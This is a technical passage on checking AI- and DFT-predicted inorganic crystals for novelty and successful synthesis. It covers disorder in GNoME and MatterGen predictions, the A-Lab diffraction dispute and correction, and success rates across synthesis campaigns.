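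They then applied the model to computed databases. It classified 39% to 47% of the Materials Project compounds without an ICSD match as disordered, and 80% to 84% of GNoME's compounds. The lower figures come from a strict setting that wrongly flags under 5% of ordered ICSD structures. That error rate is too low to explain the 80% result, but the model may be less reliable on GNoME's formulas, which differ greatly from those it trained on.

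Xin and colleagues found a separate sign of the same problem. Among the four-element GNoME structures that their models classified as synthesizable, 45,195 contained at least three metals. Of these, 39,067 (86%) had two metals with radii within 15% of each other. Jakob and colleagues found that similar size is necessary but not sufficient for mixing, so the metals in some of these structures may not mix.

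In two small tests on outside data, the model classified nine of Cheetham and Seshadri's ten compounds as disordered, along with 16 of 23 compounds from A-Lab, a robotic laboratory. All 23 A-Lab compounds have known disordered forms, but the model missed seven of them, so a low score doesn't establish that a compound will be ordered. The model gives one score per formula, so it can't predict which elements will mix or at what temperature.

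Its training labels are also uncertain for elements that are hard to tell apart with X-rays. In Al4FeCo3, a compound that Di Gianluca and colleagues made, ordering of iron and cobalt would add diffraction lines at most 0.04% as intense as the strongest line. An ICSD entry for such a compound may record an order that nobody could have observed.

### Finding the disordered parent

A predicted ordered crystal may be one particular arrangement of a disordered compound that is already in the ICSD. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* calls the prediction an ordered child and the known compound its disordered parent. The method starts from the predicted crystal and finds the more symmetric space groups that the crystal's space group could derive from. In each of these, positions that were separate in the prediction become equivalent, so the elements on them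 have to share a single position. The method then creates a label listing the space group, the occupied positions and the elements on each, and searches the ICSD for the same label. For the ordered sulfide Cu2GeS3, it finds a cubic parent in which copper and germanium share one position.

The researchers tested the method on 35 compounds that A-Lab had reported making. In 16 cases, it found the same parents that Leeman and colleagues had found by hand. It also found parents for three more compounds for which they had only suspected one. The table gives, for several sets of ordered structures, the share that have a disordered parent in the ICSD.

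| Set of ordered structures | Number | Share with a known disordered parent |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab compounds | 35 | 60% |
| Ordered ICSD entries | 58,116 | 6.1% |
| Materials Project, up to 20 atoms per cell | 36,183 | 23.3% |
| Sample from Alexandria and the Materials Project | 50,000 | 3.8% |
| Sample from GNoME | 50,000 | 0.7% |
| Output of the generative model MiAD | 10,000 | 14.2% |
| Output of the generative model MatterGen | 10,000 | 6.9% |
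| Output of the generative model WyFormer | 10,000 | 3.4% |

The family-tree method's 0.7% for GNoME is far below the classifier's 80% to 84% because it counts only compounds whose disordered parent someone has already made and recorded. The classifier instead estimates whether a compound would disorder. Most of GNoME's unusual combinations of elements have no recorded disordered parent. The researchers therefore warn that the family-tree figures are lower bounds and don't show that computed structures are less prone to disorder.

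The method also concentrates on orderings that fit in the parent's own unit cell, so it may miss those that need a larger one. WyFormer's share may be low because it generates crystals within a chosen symmetry, while MiAD and MatterGen place atoms without that constraint. Models without the constraint often produce crystals with no symmetry, and many of these are ordered versions of known disordered compounds.

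### MatterGen's TaCr2O6

MatterGen, a generative model from Microsoft, proposes crystals with requested properties. In a January 2025 demonstration, the team made one of its proposals, the hard oxide TaCr2O6, from chromium metal and tantalum oxide. Tantalum and chromium have separate positions in the predicted crystal, but they shared one in the sample, and the team reported a disordered version, Ta1/3Cr2/3O2.

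Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, points out that chemists reported the disordered oxide Ta1/2Cr1/2O2 in 1971 and solved its structure in 1972. Its unit cell matches that of the new sample to within 0.03% along one axis and 0.6% along the other. The two descriptions look different because the 1972 one rotates the cell by 90 degrees. MatterGen's reference data included the 1972 structure, but the novelty check did not match it to the prediction, which has a different formula, separate positions for the metals and a cell three times as long.

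The sample may have been even closer to the old compound than the team thought. Their structural fit assumed that the atoms don't vibrate at all, which is physically impossible and distorts the calculated mixture of elements. Juelsholt refitted the same diffraction data and got Ta0.43Cr0.57O2, with 10% by weight of leftover chromium oxide instead of the 2% the team reported. If the starting mixture had the intended ratio of metals, that much leftover oxide would leave about Ta0.40Cr0.60O2, which roughly agrees with the refitted composition. Juelsholt cautions that missing details about the instrument make the exact composition uncertain.

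Nobody had reported the exact composition TaCr2O6 before, so the novelty claim is partly correct. But tantalum and chromium can mix in this structure over a wide range of ratios, so the number of possible "new" compositions is essentially unlimited. Juelsholt would count one as a discovery only if nobody had explored that part of the range, or if the exact ratio gave a better property. TaCr2O6 meets neither condition. Its measured bulk modulus, a measure of stiffness, is 169 GPa, compared with 181 GPa for the old compound. Juelsholt found no other previously reported compounds among MatterGen's public predictions, apart from some iron oxides that its developers had already flagged as probably disordered.

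### How computed proposals differ from past discoveries

Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, compared predictions with the history of the ICSD. They sorted 167,500 entries into groups of similar structures and went through them in order of publication year. Of 16,582 newly reported formulas, 82.9% joined an existing group. The share of entries that started a new group fell from 40.2% in the 1930s to 2.6% in the 2010s. Most real discoveries are therefore variations on known structures, so a prediction with a close relative in the ICSD is more credible, though also less novel.

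They then checked what share of computed structures fall within groups known by 2010. It was 36.4% for a GNoME sample and 35.8% for "theoretical" entries in the Materials Project, compared with 60.6% for ICSD entries published later. The similar rates for GNoME and the Materials Project suggest that the departure from known structures comes from computation in general, not AI in particular. A structure outside the known groups isn't necessarily a new type, since 39% of the later ICSD entries also fell outside them.

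Comparing formulas is more useful for checking novelty. None of the 5,000 GNoME compounds in the sample shared a formula with an ICSD entry published since 1980, compared with 4.9% for MatterGen and 21.8% for the "theoretical" Materials Project entries. About one in five of these supposedly unmade Materials Project compounds therefore has a composition that chemists have made, perhaps with a different structure. DeepMind doesn't fully explain how it chose the public GNoME sample. Nguyen and colleagues also used a copy of the ICSD that ends in 2015, so the overlap with today's records may be larger.

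### Searching for earlier reports

An agent that finds no match in the Materials Project has searched only one collection of mostly ordered crystals. A thorough search takes these steps:

1. Write down what is supposed to be new. Antypov, Vasylenko and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Crystalline Inorganic Solids in the Digital Age*, separate new compositions from new structures, and a new ordering of a known disordered compound is a third, weaker claim. The report should also name the databases, the search date and the rule for deciding that two crystals match. The rule matters because, as Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Crystal Structural Prototypes*, found with one automatic fingerprint, changing the tolerance for counting neighboring atoms altered the label of up to 76% of structures.
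2. Merge the similar elements and simplify the formula. Treat all rare earths and yttrium as one element, do the same for zirconium and hafnium, and try other pairs that are close in size and charge. TbHo2Tm9Co4, another GNoME entry, becomes Ln12Co4, or Ln3Co, where Ln is any rare earth. Chemists have known compounds of this type for decades.
3. Look for the disordered parent in the ICSD itself, including its disordered entries. Search by the set of elements and not by the formula, because the parent may have a different ratio, as Ta1/2Cr1/2O2 does. Compare the cell dimensions after allowing for doubled or tripled edges and rotated axes. The family-tree program is public and can run the first pass, but only a hit is informative.
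4. Ignore the "theoretical" label, which was wrong for YSnCu, and search for the formula directly. The opposite error also occurs. Juelsholt found that the Materials Project marked a Ta2CrO6 structure as experimentally verified, although at that ratio the real compound has a different, distorted structure.
5. Search beyond the ICSD, which contains only compounds whose structures someone has solved. Other collections include the Crystallography Open Database, the Powder Diffraction File and the Materials Platform for Data Science. Then read the papers on the whole chemical system. A 1974 study of yttrium, cobalt and silicon lists the composition YCoSi3 without giving its structure, and Di Gianluca and colleagues found it only after choosing that compound as a target. At first they also missed the papers on ScCrC2 and YCoSi. In all, five of their 34 targets, including YSnCu, already had an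 earlier report of some kind. Try every way of writing the formula, since older papers may use fractions or a different order of elements.
6. Search for close chemical analogues by replacing each element with its neighbors in the same column of the periodic table, or one rare earth with another. A known analogue suggests a synthesis route, but it also limits how much novelty the announcement can claim.
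7. Word the claim to match what the search found. YAl3Cu2, which Di Gianluca and colleagues made, has a composition that nobody had reported and mostly the predicted order. But YAl2Cu3, with the same type of structure and with aluminum and copper sharing one of its positions, was already known, so they left YAl3Cu2 out of their count of new compounds.

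## Establishing that the predicted compound was made

Once a literature search suggests that a compound would be new, someone has to make it and show what the sample contains. The main evidence is usually powder X-ray diffraction, which is quick but easy to misread. The best-documented example comes from A-Lab, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's robotic laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues then re-examined the same diffraction patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new.

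### How diffraction identifies a crystal

X-rays reflect from parallel layers of atoms in a crystal. The reflection is strong only at angles where the waves from successive layers arrive in step:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the X-ray wavelength, d is the distance between layers, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. A powder contains crystals facing in every direction, so one scan records all the strong reflections as a series of lines, plotted against 2θ. The line positions depend on the size and shape of the unit cell. The line intensities depend on which atoms are where, because an atom scatters X-rays roughly in proportion to its number of electrons.

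The diffraction pattern of a mixture is the sum of the patterns of its phases. In a complicated pattern, many lines overlap, and quite different crystals can give nearly the same pattern.

In Rietveld refinement, the researcher supplies a structure for each phase that might be present. A program calculates the pattern these phases would give and compares it with the measured one at every angle. It then adjusts the cell edges, atomic positions, line widths and amount of each phase to reduce the difference. The usual measure of the remaining difference is:

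Rwp = √[ Σ w (measured − calculated)² / Σ w (measured)² ]

The sums run over all the angles, and w gives more weight to the more precise points. The program can fit only the structures it is given, so if the sample contains another phase, the program may distort the supplied structures to compensate.

### Superlattice lines

When two elements occupy separate positions in a crystal instead of sharing one, the diffraction pattern can gain extra lines, called superlattice lines. These are the most direct X-ray evidence that a predicted order is present.

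One of A-Lab's targets, Mg3NiO4, has the same basic structure as rock salt, with nickel in a quarter of the metal positions. In the predicted order, layers that are half nickel and half magnesium alternate with layers of magnesium alone, and every layer holds the same amount of oxygen. At 21.1°, the waves from neighboring layers are exactly out of step, so they cancel except for the difference between the layers:

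(Ni + Mg) − (Mg + Mg) = Ni − Mg = 28 − 12 = 16 electrons

The line's intensity depends on the square of this difference in electrons, so it should be easy to see. If the metals mix at random, every layer has the same average composition and the line disappears. For manganese and iron, which have 25 and 26 electrons, the difference would be one electron, so the line would be about 256 times weaker and an ordinary scan would miss it.

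Leeman and colleagues worked out what the predicted order would do to the patterns of A-Lab's targets. Six of them show how much the usefulness of X-rays varies:

| Target | Elements that order | Effect of the order on the pattern | What the measured pattern shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mg3NiO4 | Magnesium, nickel | New line at 21.1° | No such line |
| Zn3Ni4(SbO6)2 | Nickel, antimony | Very strong line at 17.9° | Much closer to the disordered version |
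| Mg3MnNi3O8 | Magnesium, nickel | Line at 18.4° grows from 33% to 59% of the strongest line | Line far weaker than the ordered model gives |
| MgV4Cu3O14 | Magnesium, copper | New line at 9.3° | Nothing, because the scan started at 10° |
| MgTi2NiO6 | Magnesium, nickel | Small changes in intensity | Known disordered compound fits |
| Sn2Sb2Pb4O13 | Tin, antimony | Almost none | Known disordered compound fits |

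### Why a good fit is not proof

Rwp does not reflect how much each mismatch matters. A slightly wrong line shape can raise it as much as a line that the model misses entirely, although the missed line may mean that the whole structure is wrong. If a predicted superlattice line is absent from the measured pattern, Rwp may hardly change, but the absence may still rule out the predicted order. A reader should therefore check the plotted difference between the measured and calculated patterns for lines that don't belong to any phase in the model.

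A model with more adjustable parameters tends to fit the data better whether or not it is right. An ordered model usually has more parameters than a disordered one because it is less symmetric. If the two fit about equally well, Leeman and colleagues prefer the more symmetric one. They also cite a study in which four different structures of an organic compound had similar powder patterns.

A-Lab's software had a weakness of this kind. According to Szymanski and colleagues, a neural network first named the phases in each sample, and a reinforcement-learning agent then ran the Rietveld refinement. The agent was rewarded for lowering Rwp in few steps. It was trained on eight patterns from samples of one known compound, Li2MnO3, and tested on three mixtures of two compounds. Neither task required it to distinguish a new compound from a known relative.

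The agent could also change a cell edge by up to 10%. Some adjustment was necessary because PBE overestimates cell volumes by about 4%, which moves a diffraction line near 43° by about 0.6°. The team corrected much of this error with a separate model. But a 10% range is wide enough to make the lines of a predicted compound match those of a known one with a slightly different cell.

### The evidence a claim needs

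Looking only for signs of the new compound isn't enough, because chemists already know so many others that might explain the same pattern. The standard that Leeman and colleagues describe amounts to these checks:

1. Fit known phases first. These include unreacted ingredients, simpler compounds of the same elements, known compounds with other ratios, and contamination from the crucible. The new compound belongs in the model only if no reasonable mixture of known phases explains the pattern as well.
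2. Fit ordered and disordered models to the same data, and show the measured intensity at the angles where they differ. The scan has to start at a low enough angle and run long enough to record weak lines. A-Lab's scans took eight minutes.
3. Measure the composition by a separate method. An electron microscope can identify elements from the X-rays they emit, and another common method dissolves the sample and measures the light from its elements in a hot plasma. Weighing the ingredients correctly isn't sufficient. In one failed A-Lab synthesis, of CaCr2P2O9, Szymanski and colleagues found 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom instead of 0.66, because some of the phosphorus had evaporated.
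4. Make the sample as pure as possible. A composition measured over a whole powder is an average of its phases, so it can match the target even if the target is absent. A-Lab stopped improving a recipe once the target made up more than half of the sample, which Leeman and colleagues call anomalous in solid-state chemistry.
5. Use neutron diffraction if the elements scatter X-rays alike. Neutrons scatter from nuclei, so neighbors in the periodic table can look very different. Manganese and iron even scatter them with opposite signs. In phosphates containing nickel and either zinc or cobalt, neutrons showed that nickel slightly prefers the smaller of two metal positions.
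6. Grow a single crystal if possible. It allows each reflection to be measured separately, so weak lines no longer disappear under strong ones. It doesn't change how strongly each element scatters X-rays, though, and one crystal may not represent the rest of the powder.

### What A-Lab reported

A-Lab took its targets from the Materials Project, choosing compounds labeled "theoretical" that lay within 10 meV per atom of the hull. For each target, models trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and ran the diffraction scan. If the target made up less than half of the sample, another algorithm chose new ingredients or temperatures.

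The algorithm's choice of ingredients could affect how much of the target formed. The first recipes for CaFe2P2O9 produced two phosphates that would release only 8 meV per atom by reacting to form the target, too little to drive the reaction. A different pairing of ingredients produced another intermediate, which would release 77 meV per atom in forming the target, and the target then made up 75% of the sample.

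### The critique

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected on social media soon after the paper appeared. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported that he argued in a letter to Nature that some calculated patterns differed greatly from the measured ones. He then did a full re-analysis with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, Leeman and others.

They examined 43 compounds, the 41 from the robots and two that people had made by reheating failed samples. Seven of the 43 were less than half target by weight. Among the other 36, the re-analysis found four recurring errors:

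| Error | Compounds affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is very poor, often with strong lines unexplained | 18 |
| The fitted structure is not the predicted one | 8 |
| The prediction is ordered, but nothing shows the order, and a disordered version is known | 24 |
| The compound is already in the ICSD | 3 |

Many compounds had more than one error, and only CaFe2P2O9 had none. The estimate that two thirds of the successes were probably known disordered compounds comes from the third error.

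Mg3NiO4, one of the two compounds that people had made, shows how the re-analysis worked. The Materials Project's structure is ordered, but the structure file published with the A-Lab paper has magnesium and nickel sharing one position, so the fit was never a test of the prediction. The line at 21.1° is missing from the measured pattern, which rules out the predicted order as the main phase. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix freely, and the cell edge of the mixture shrinks almost in proportion to its nickel content. The edge is 4.2140 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide and 4.1718 for pure nickel oxide. The sample's edge was 4.2031, which gives:

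nickel share = (4.2140 − 4.2031) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) = 0.26

In Mg3NiO4, a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel. The sample had this composition, but it was an ordinary mixture of two oxides that chemists had studied for years.

Leeman and colleagues explained the diffraction pattern of the Ba2ZrSnO6 sample as a mixture of 44% BaSnO3 by weight, 21% of the known disordered compound BaSn0.5Zr0.5O3, and unreacted tin and zirconium oxides. Five more targets were versions of the lead–antimony oxide in Naples yellow, a pigment that dates back to ancient Egypt.

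The re-analysis also has limits. The critics had to reconstruct the measured data from published plots, which lowered the data's quality, and they say their fits are not definitive. They fully refitted only some of the 43 patterns. For the rest, they mostly matched line positions to known phases, which shows that another explanation is possible but not that it is correct.

They accepted that three of the 58 targets (5%) had formed as predicted: CaFe2P2O9, MnAgO2 and Y3In2Ga3O12. Counting the last two was generous, because their published fits were poor. All three compounds had been reported before. Mineralogists had described CaFe2P2O9 as a mineral in 2023, and Szymanski and colleagues themselves list a 2007 synthesis of MnAgO2.

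### Ceder's reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team with Yan Zeng, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 to Palgrave's first criticisms. According to Chemistry World (2024), he posted additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He conceded that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. His reply did not establish whether the automated refinements were good enough to support the claimed syntheses.

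In *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they refitted the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the platform's 40 reported successes. The other four are inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone. They dropped a 41st compound, Zn2Cr3FeO8, because the platform's training data had included it by mistake. Leeman and colleagues had objected to this compound because chemists had reported the same composition in 1970, with chromium and iron mixed.

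Reviewers checked the new fits. According to the correction, "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The correction also replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the paper's title, which was originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

For the manual check, the team looked for known phases that could explain each pattern and compared their fits with the target's, a comparison that the original paper lacked. Szymanski and colleagues say that in all 36 cases, only a model that includes the target gives a satisfactory fit.

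Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, gives a misidentification rate of 12%, or five of the original 41 compounds. This slightly misstates the correction, because four of the five are undecided and the fifth was removed from the count for a different reason. Dairaghi also reports that the A-Lab group has published a newer analysis method that sends ambiguous patterns to a human expert.

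### What each side counts as success

| Standard | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | The software finds the target in the sample | 41 of 58 |
| Corrected paper, 2026 | A manual fit needs the target, ordered or disordered, at any purity | 36 of 57, with four inconclusive |
| Critics, structure only | The predicted structure formed | 3 of 58 |
| Critics, structure and novelty | The predicted structure formed and nobody had reported it | 0 of 58 |

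Much of the disagreement comes from disorder. The A-Lab team (Szymanski and colleagues) counts a disordered sample as a success if it keeps the target's composition and basic structure, since DFT databases can list only ordered versions. The critics reply that order often changes a compound's properties and may be the only difference between a predicted compound and a known one. The two sides largely agree about the Mg3NiO4 sample. In the corrected supplement, the A-Lab team matches it to a series of mixed oxides that physicists described in 1992, but still counts it as one of two extra successes made by hand.

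The critics have the stronger argument when the claim concerns a new material with a calculated band gap, because that gap was calculated for the ordered crystal. The team's standard is reasonable for the narrower claim that a robot with no recipe for a compound can often work out how to make it or a disordered version of it.

Some disagreements are about what the samples contain. For K2TiCr(PO4)3, the critics fit the pattern with the known phosphate K2Ti2(PO4)3 and chromium oxide, which also explains several lines that the original fit left out. If they are right, little or no chromium entered the phosphate. Measuring the composition of individual grains would show whether it did. The corrected paper instead estimates the compositions of suspected mixed crystals from their cell edges, which is a less direct test.

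The critics may be wrong about the order in at least one compound, KNaTi2(PO5)2. They list it among the compounds with no evidence of order, but the team cites a 1991 neutron and X-ray study that found its sodium and potassium mostly or completely ordered. The predicted structure may therefore be right, although the compound is not new.

The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or a closely related composition for 38 of the 42 targets that it does not mark as failed. The other four, KBaGdWO6, KBaPrWO6, Mn7(P2O7)4 and CaNi(PO3)4, are therefore the best remaining candidates for new compounds. Leeman and colleagues found the original fits for the first three too poor to be evidence of anything. The calculated pattern of CaNi(PO3)4 is almost identical to that of the known Ni2(PO3)4, so it is hard to tell from X-rays whether any calcium entered the crystal. The original team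 has since refitted its patterns by hand, but a convincing claim to have made any of the four would still need a purer sample and a measured composition.

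## How often predicted compounds form

The A-Lab dispute left open how many of the compounds that databases list as stable can be made in a laboratory. In November 2026, Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida published a smaller test with stricter rules. They tried to make 34 three-element compounds that the Materials Project, the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD) or Alexandria lists on or near the hull. Eight formed, either in the predicted structure or in another structure with the same composition. Only three of the eight were new.

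### How the Florida team chose its targets

All 34 compounds had to suit arc melting, in which an electric arc melts pieces of the pure elements together under argon. The team flipped each metal button and remelted it, three to five times in all. The targets came from three lists, each based on a rough idea of which predictions might come true:

- List A had 10 targets within 100 meV per atom of the Materials Project or OQMD hull. All contained three elements that had no known compound together, so there might be undiscovered ones. None formed.
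- List B had 16 targets on the OQMD hull. Their elements had exactly one known three-element compound, which the team expected to make the hull more reliable. Three formed.
- List C had eight targets on an Alexandria hull computed with the functional PBEsol. The disorder model by Jakob and colleagues gave each of them a probability below 0.2 that its elements would share positions. Five formed.

The three new compounds, GdPt2Ge, TiPt5Si and ZrPt5Si, all came from List B. List C had the best success rate, but the team counted none of its five compounds as new because of the earlier reports already described.

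### How the team judged each sample

The team compared each X-ray pattern with known structures, with the databases' predictions, and with a fully disordered version of every ordered structure. A target counted as formed if the phase with its composition made up the largest share of the sample. The refinement could change a database structure's cell edges by at most 2%, a much tighter limit than A-Lab's.

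The team tested for order by looking for superlattice lines. If the ordered model gave a line well above the noise but the measured diffraction pattern lacked it, they classified the sample as a disordered parent of the predicted compound.

| Outcome | Targets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted structure | 6 | ZrPt5Si, 97% of its sample by weight |
| Another structure with the same composition | 2 | YCoSi3, in a structure 8 meV per atom above the predicted one |
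| Disordered parent of the predicted structure | 10 | Sc3Pd2Cu, with copper and palladium mixed |
| Other solid solution | 1 | ScPd2Au |
| Several other phases | 11 | GdFeGe3, which separated into three known phases |
| Unresolved | 4 | La2PdAu2 |

Some of the successes in the table are less clear than they look. The team chose GdPt2Ge because of a structure in OQMD, but the sample had a different structure, the one with the lowest energy in Alexandria. It still counted as a success because the rule accepts the lowest-energy structure from any database that puts the compound below the hull. In TiPt5Si, the diffraction pattern shows that platinum has its own positions, but it can't show whether titanium and silicon are also ordered.

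Some of the failures are uncertain too. X-rays couldn't distinguish the ordered and disordered models for three of the ten disordered parents (Al8FeCo7, Al4FeCo3 and Al2MnAu6), so these may have the predicted order. Neutron diffraction could settle the question for the first two.

The largest uncertainty comes from heat treatment. The team annealed only eight samples, holding them at 1,000 °C for a week. They judged all 15 samples in the last two rows of the table as they came out of the arc melter. ZrPt5Si made up only 29% of its sample before annealing and 97% after, so without annealing it would probably have counted as a failure. Some of the 15 might also form if annealed, so the success rate of 24% (8 of 34) is probably lower than it would be with more annealing.

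### How well the hulls predicted the outcome

Thirty-one of the targets appear in at least two of the databases. For 14 of these, the composition lies below the hull in one database and above it in another. Ti2Pt8Ge, for instance, is 4 meV per atom below the hull in OQMD, 45 below in the Materials Project and 103 above in Alexandria. OQMD and Alexandria use the same competing phases for it but list different lowest-energy structures, so at least one of their two values is wrong.

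Going by the published values, targets formed more often when the databases agreed that they were below the hull. Of the 13 targets listed in two or more databases and placed below the hull by all of them, six formed. Of the 14 on which the databases disagree, two formed. The other seven, which were either above every hull or listed in only one database, did not form. Looking up a compound in all three databases takes a few minutes and can give some indication of whether it will form.

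A large margin below the hull didn't guarantee that a compound would form. GdFeGe3 is 19 meV per atom below the OQMD hull and 31 meV per atom below the Alexandria hull, and its disorder probability is about 0.01, but it separated into known phases. Its predicted structure has imaginary phonon modes. So does every structure below the hull for seven other targets, and none of the eight targets formed.

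### A filter with three conditions

Di Gianluca and colleagues found that three conditions, none of which needs new DFT calculations, would have picked out all the successes:

1. The disorder probability is below 0.2.
2. The composition lies below the OQMD hull.
3. At least one of the structures below the hull is dynamically stable, according to phonons from the machine-learned potential MatterSim.

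Eleven targets met all three conditions, and eight of them formed. None of the other 23 targets formed. Disorder was the most useful condition, ruling out 17 of the 23 on its own. The hull condition ruled out three more, and the phonon condition ruled out the last three. The three targets that met all the conditions but did not form were TiPt5Ge, Ti2Pt8Si and Gd2Fe3Ge5. The Ti2Pt8Si sample instead contained a phase with the predicted structure of TiPt5Si, one of the new compounds.

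The team chose this combination after seeing the results, so 8 of 11 probably overstates how well it would do on new compounds. There are several specific reasons for caution:

- The cutoff of 0.2 wasn't entirely fitted afterward, because the team had used it to select List C. But ZrPt5Si has a disorder probability that rounds to 0.20, so a slightly stricter cutoff would have rejected the purest of the three new compounds.
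- The choice of OQMD matters. ScCrC2 is about 26 meV per atom above the hull in both other databases, so either of them would have rejected a compound that exists.
- The filter did best on compositions that chemists had already reported. All four of those that passed it formed, compared with four of the seven that nobody had reported. That may reflect the disorder model's training on known crystals.
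- If the three undecided samples turn out to be ordered, the filter wrongly rejected three compounds, since all three have disorder probabilities above 0.5.
- With only 11 cases, a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 94% would be consistent with the result.

A proper test would fix the three conditions in advance and apply them to compositions that nobody has studied. Researchers would then try to make perhaps 20 compounds that pass and 20 that fail, and anneal all the samples. The person who interprets the diffraction patterns should not know which compounds passed. The test has to include compounds that fail, to measure how many good ones the filter rejects.

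### Earlier campaigns

The best result came from a single family, compounds with three elements in equal amounts and 18 outer electrons per formula unit. In 2015, Gautier, Zhang and colleagues, in *Prediction and accelerated laboratory discovery of previously unknown 18-electron ABX compounds*, considered all 483 such compounds in the groups they chose. Chemists had already made 83. For the other 400, the team compared about 40 known structure types, checked the phonons and calculated the competing phases. They predicted that 54 were stable.

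They tried to make 16 of these by arc melting and annealing, and all except AlNiP formed in the predicted structure. Electron diffraction and composition measurements on individual grains confirmed each of the 15 new compounds, though only six of the samples were a single phase. The team also tried nine compounds that they had predicted to be unstable, such as ScIrTe, and none formed. However, they had mostly avoided compounds that were only slightly below the hull.

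A year later, Narayan, Bhutani and colleagues reported the opposite result in *Computational and experimental investigation for new transition metal selenides and sulfides* (2016). They studied 27 combinations of a metal such as strontium or lead, a transition metal, and sulfur or selenium, none of which had an entry in the ICSD. They accepted candidates up to 100 meV per atom above the hull to avoid missing a real compound, and expected only 5% to 10% of them to exist.

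The paper marks 15 of the 24 candidates as not forming, although it describes no experiment on one of them, BiFeSe3. Zero successes in 15 attempts isn't surprising at the expected rate. The team didn't try six other candidates. The remaining three resembled known disordered compounds with mismatched layers. The paper counts them as successes, giving 3 of 24, but they wouldn't count under the Florida study's standard.

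Montoya, Grimley and colleagues (2024), in *How the AI-assisted discovery and synthesis of a ternary oxide*, searched 192 combinations of oxygen with two other elements using CAMD, an automated system that chose its own DFT calculations. People then picked two predicted compounds from each of six combinations, but none of the 12 formed. Many required a metal in an unusually high charge state, such as ruthenium with a charge of +6 in CaRuO4, so they were prone to losing oxygen. In three of the combinations, known compounds formed in the furnace instead, which suggests that the reactions had enough heat.

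The combination of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen gave two unexpected phases. The team could isolate only one, in which they measured about 1.6 calcium atoms per ruthenium atom. Its structure is a slightly expanded version of the known CaRuO3 structure, so it is probably a new composition in a familiar structure.

In *Synthetic accessibility and sodium ion conductivity of the Na8−xAxP2O9 (NAP)*, Walters, Fei and colleagues (2025) tried to replace the titanium in the sodium conductor Na4TiP2O9 with other metals. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, only one of the substitutions predicted to be near the hull worked.

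Prein, O'Leary and colleagues describe a much broader search in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025). They used a synthesizability score and practical limits to narrow 4.4 million computed structures to about 500 oxides. An automated laboratory tried to make a subset of them, and software checked the products by X-ray diffraction. Seven of 16 targets formed, but chemists had already reported six of the seven.

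The table puts these campaigns next to A-Lab's corrected count. The last column counts compounds that nobody had reported before.

| Study | Targets | Synthesis | Formed | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 18-electron compounds | Arc melting and annealing | 15 of 16 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | Sulfides and selenides | Sealed tubes, reactive gas, thin films | 0 of 15 | 0 |
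| Montoya and colleagues | Oxides of silver, palladium and ruthenium | Heated powders | 0 of 12 | 0 as predicted |
| Walters and colleagues | Sodium phosphates | Several substitutions in one structure | One substitution | Not counted |
| Prein and colleagues | Oxides from databases | Automated laboratory | 7 of 16 | 1 |
| A-Lab, corrected | Mostly oxides and phosphates | Robots heating powders | 36 of 57, including disordered versions | 0 to 4 |
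| Di Gianluca and colleagues | Mostly metallic compounds from databases | Arc melting, some annealing | 8 of 34, including two in another structure | 3 |

### Why the rates differ so much

Chemical family seems to matter most. Gautier's team worked where simple electron counting already explains which compounds exist, and many of their targets filled gaps between known neighbors. Three-element combinations with no known compound did far worse. Narayan's team and the Florida team's List A together had 25 such targets, and none formed. Some of these combinations probably have no known compound because none is stable. Disorder may also have contributed, because every target on List A had a disorder probability above 0.2. Gautier's team did make ScRhTe, though chemists knew no compound in its part of the 18-electron family.

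The margin below the hull explains part of the difference. Gautier's six single-phase compounds are all at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, about five times the median margin of the eight that formed in Florida. But LaFeSe2, one of Narayan's candidates, had a margin of 176 meV per atom and didn't form, though the team tried it at only one temperature. Seven of Narayan's failed candidates were more than 60 meV per atom below the hull, and all seven are iron selenides, which points to an error in the calculation. The team used PBE and started every calculation with parallel magnetic moments, a risky choice for iron compounds. Gautier's compounds mostly avoid this problem because their electron shells are closed. A large margin is therefore reassuring only if the calculation method suits the compound's chemistry.

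The synthesis method affects both which compounds researchers try and which ones form. Arc melting doesn't suit elements that evaporate easily. In *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors* (2025), only 51 of 315 three-element candidates passed a check for volatility, so success rates from arc melting apply to a limited range of compounds. Sulfur and selenium limited Narayan's sealed tubes to about 700 °C. Silver oxide decomposes between 200 and 300 °C, which left Montoya's team few options for making silver compounds in a furnace.

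The success rate can depend as much on the definition of success as on the chemistry. If the Florida team had counted disordered versions, as A-Lab did, it would have succeeded in 18 of 34 attempts, or 53%, close to A-Lab's 63%. Its rate is 24% if only ordered structures count, 18% if the structure must also be a predicted lowest-energy one, and 9% if the compound must also be new by the team's standard. Gautier's 15 of 16 could also be lower under the Florida rule, which requires the target to be the largest phase, because nine of those samples contained other phases.

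The strictest of these standards is the relevant one for an announcement of a new material with a calculated band gap. Outside Gautier's family, 77 attempts in the studies by Narayan, Montoya, Prein and Di Gianluca produced at most four compounds that met that standard, or about 5%.

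## Predicted properties that measurements contradicted or confirmed

Making a predicted compound shows that it exists, but its calculated properties still need to be tested separately. Ruthenium dioxide (RuO2) is a metallic oxide that chemists have long used as a catalyst. Calculations helped start a dispute over whether it is magnetic, though nobody seriously disputed its crystal structure.

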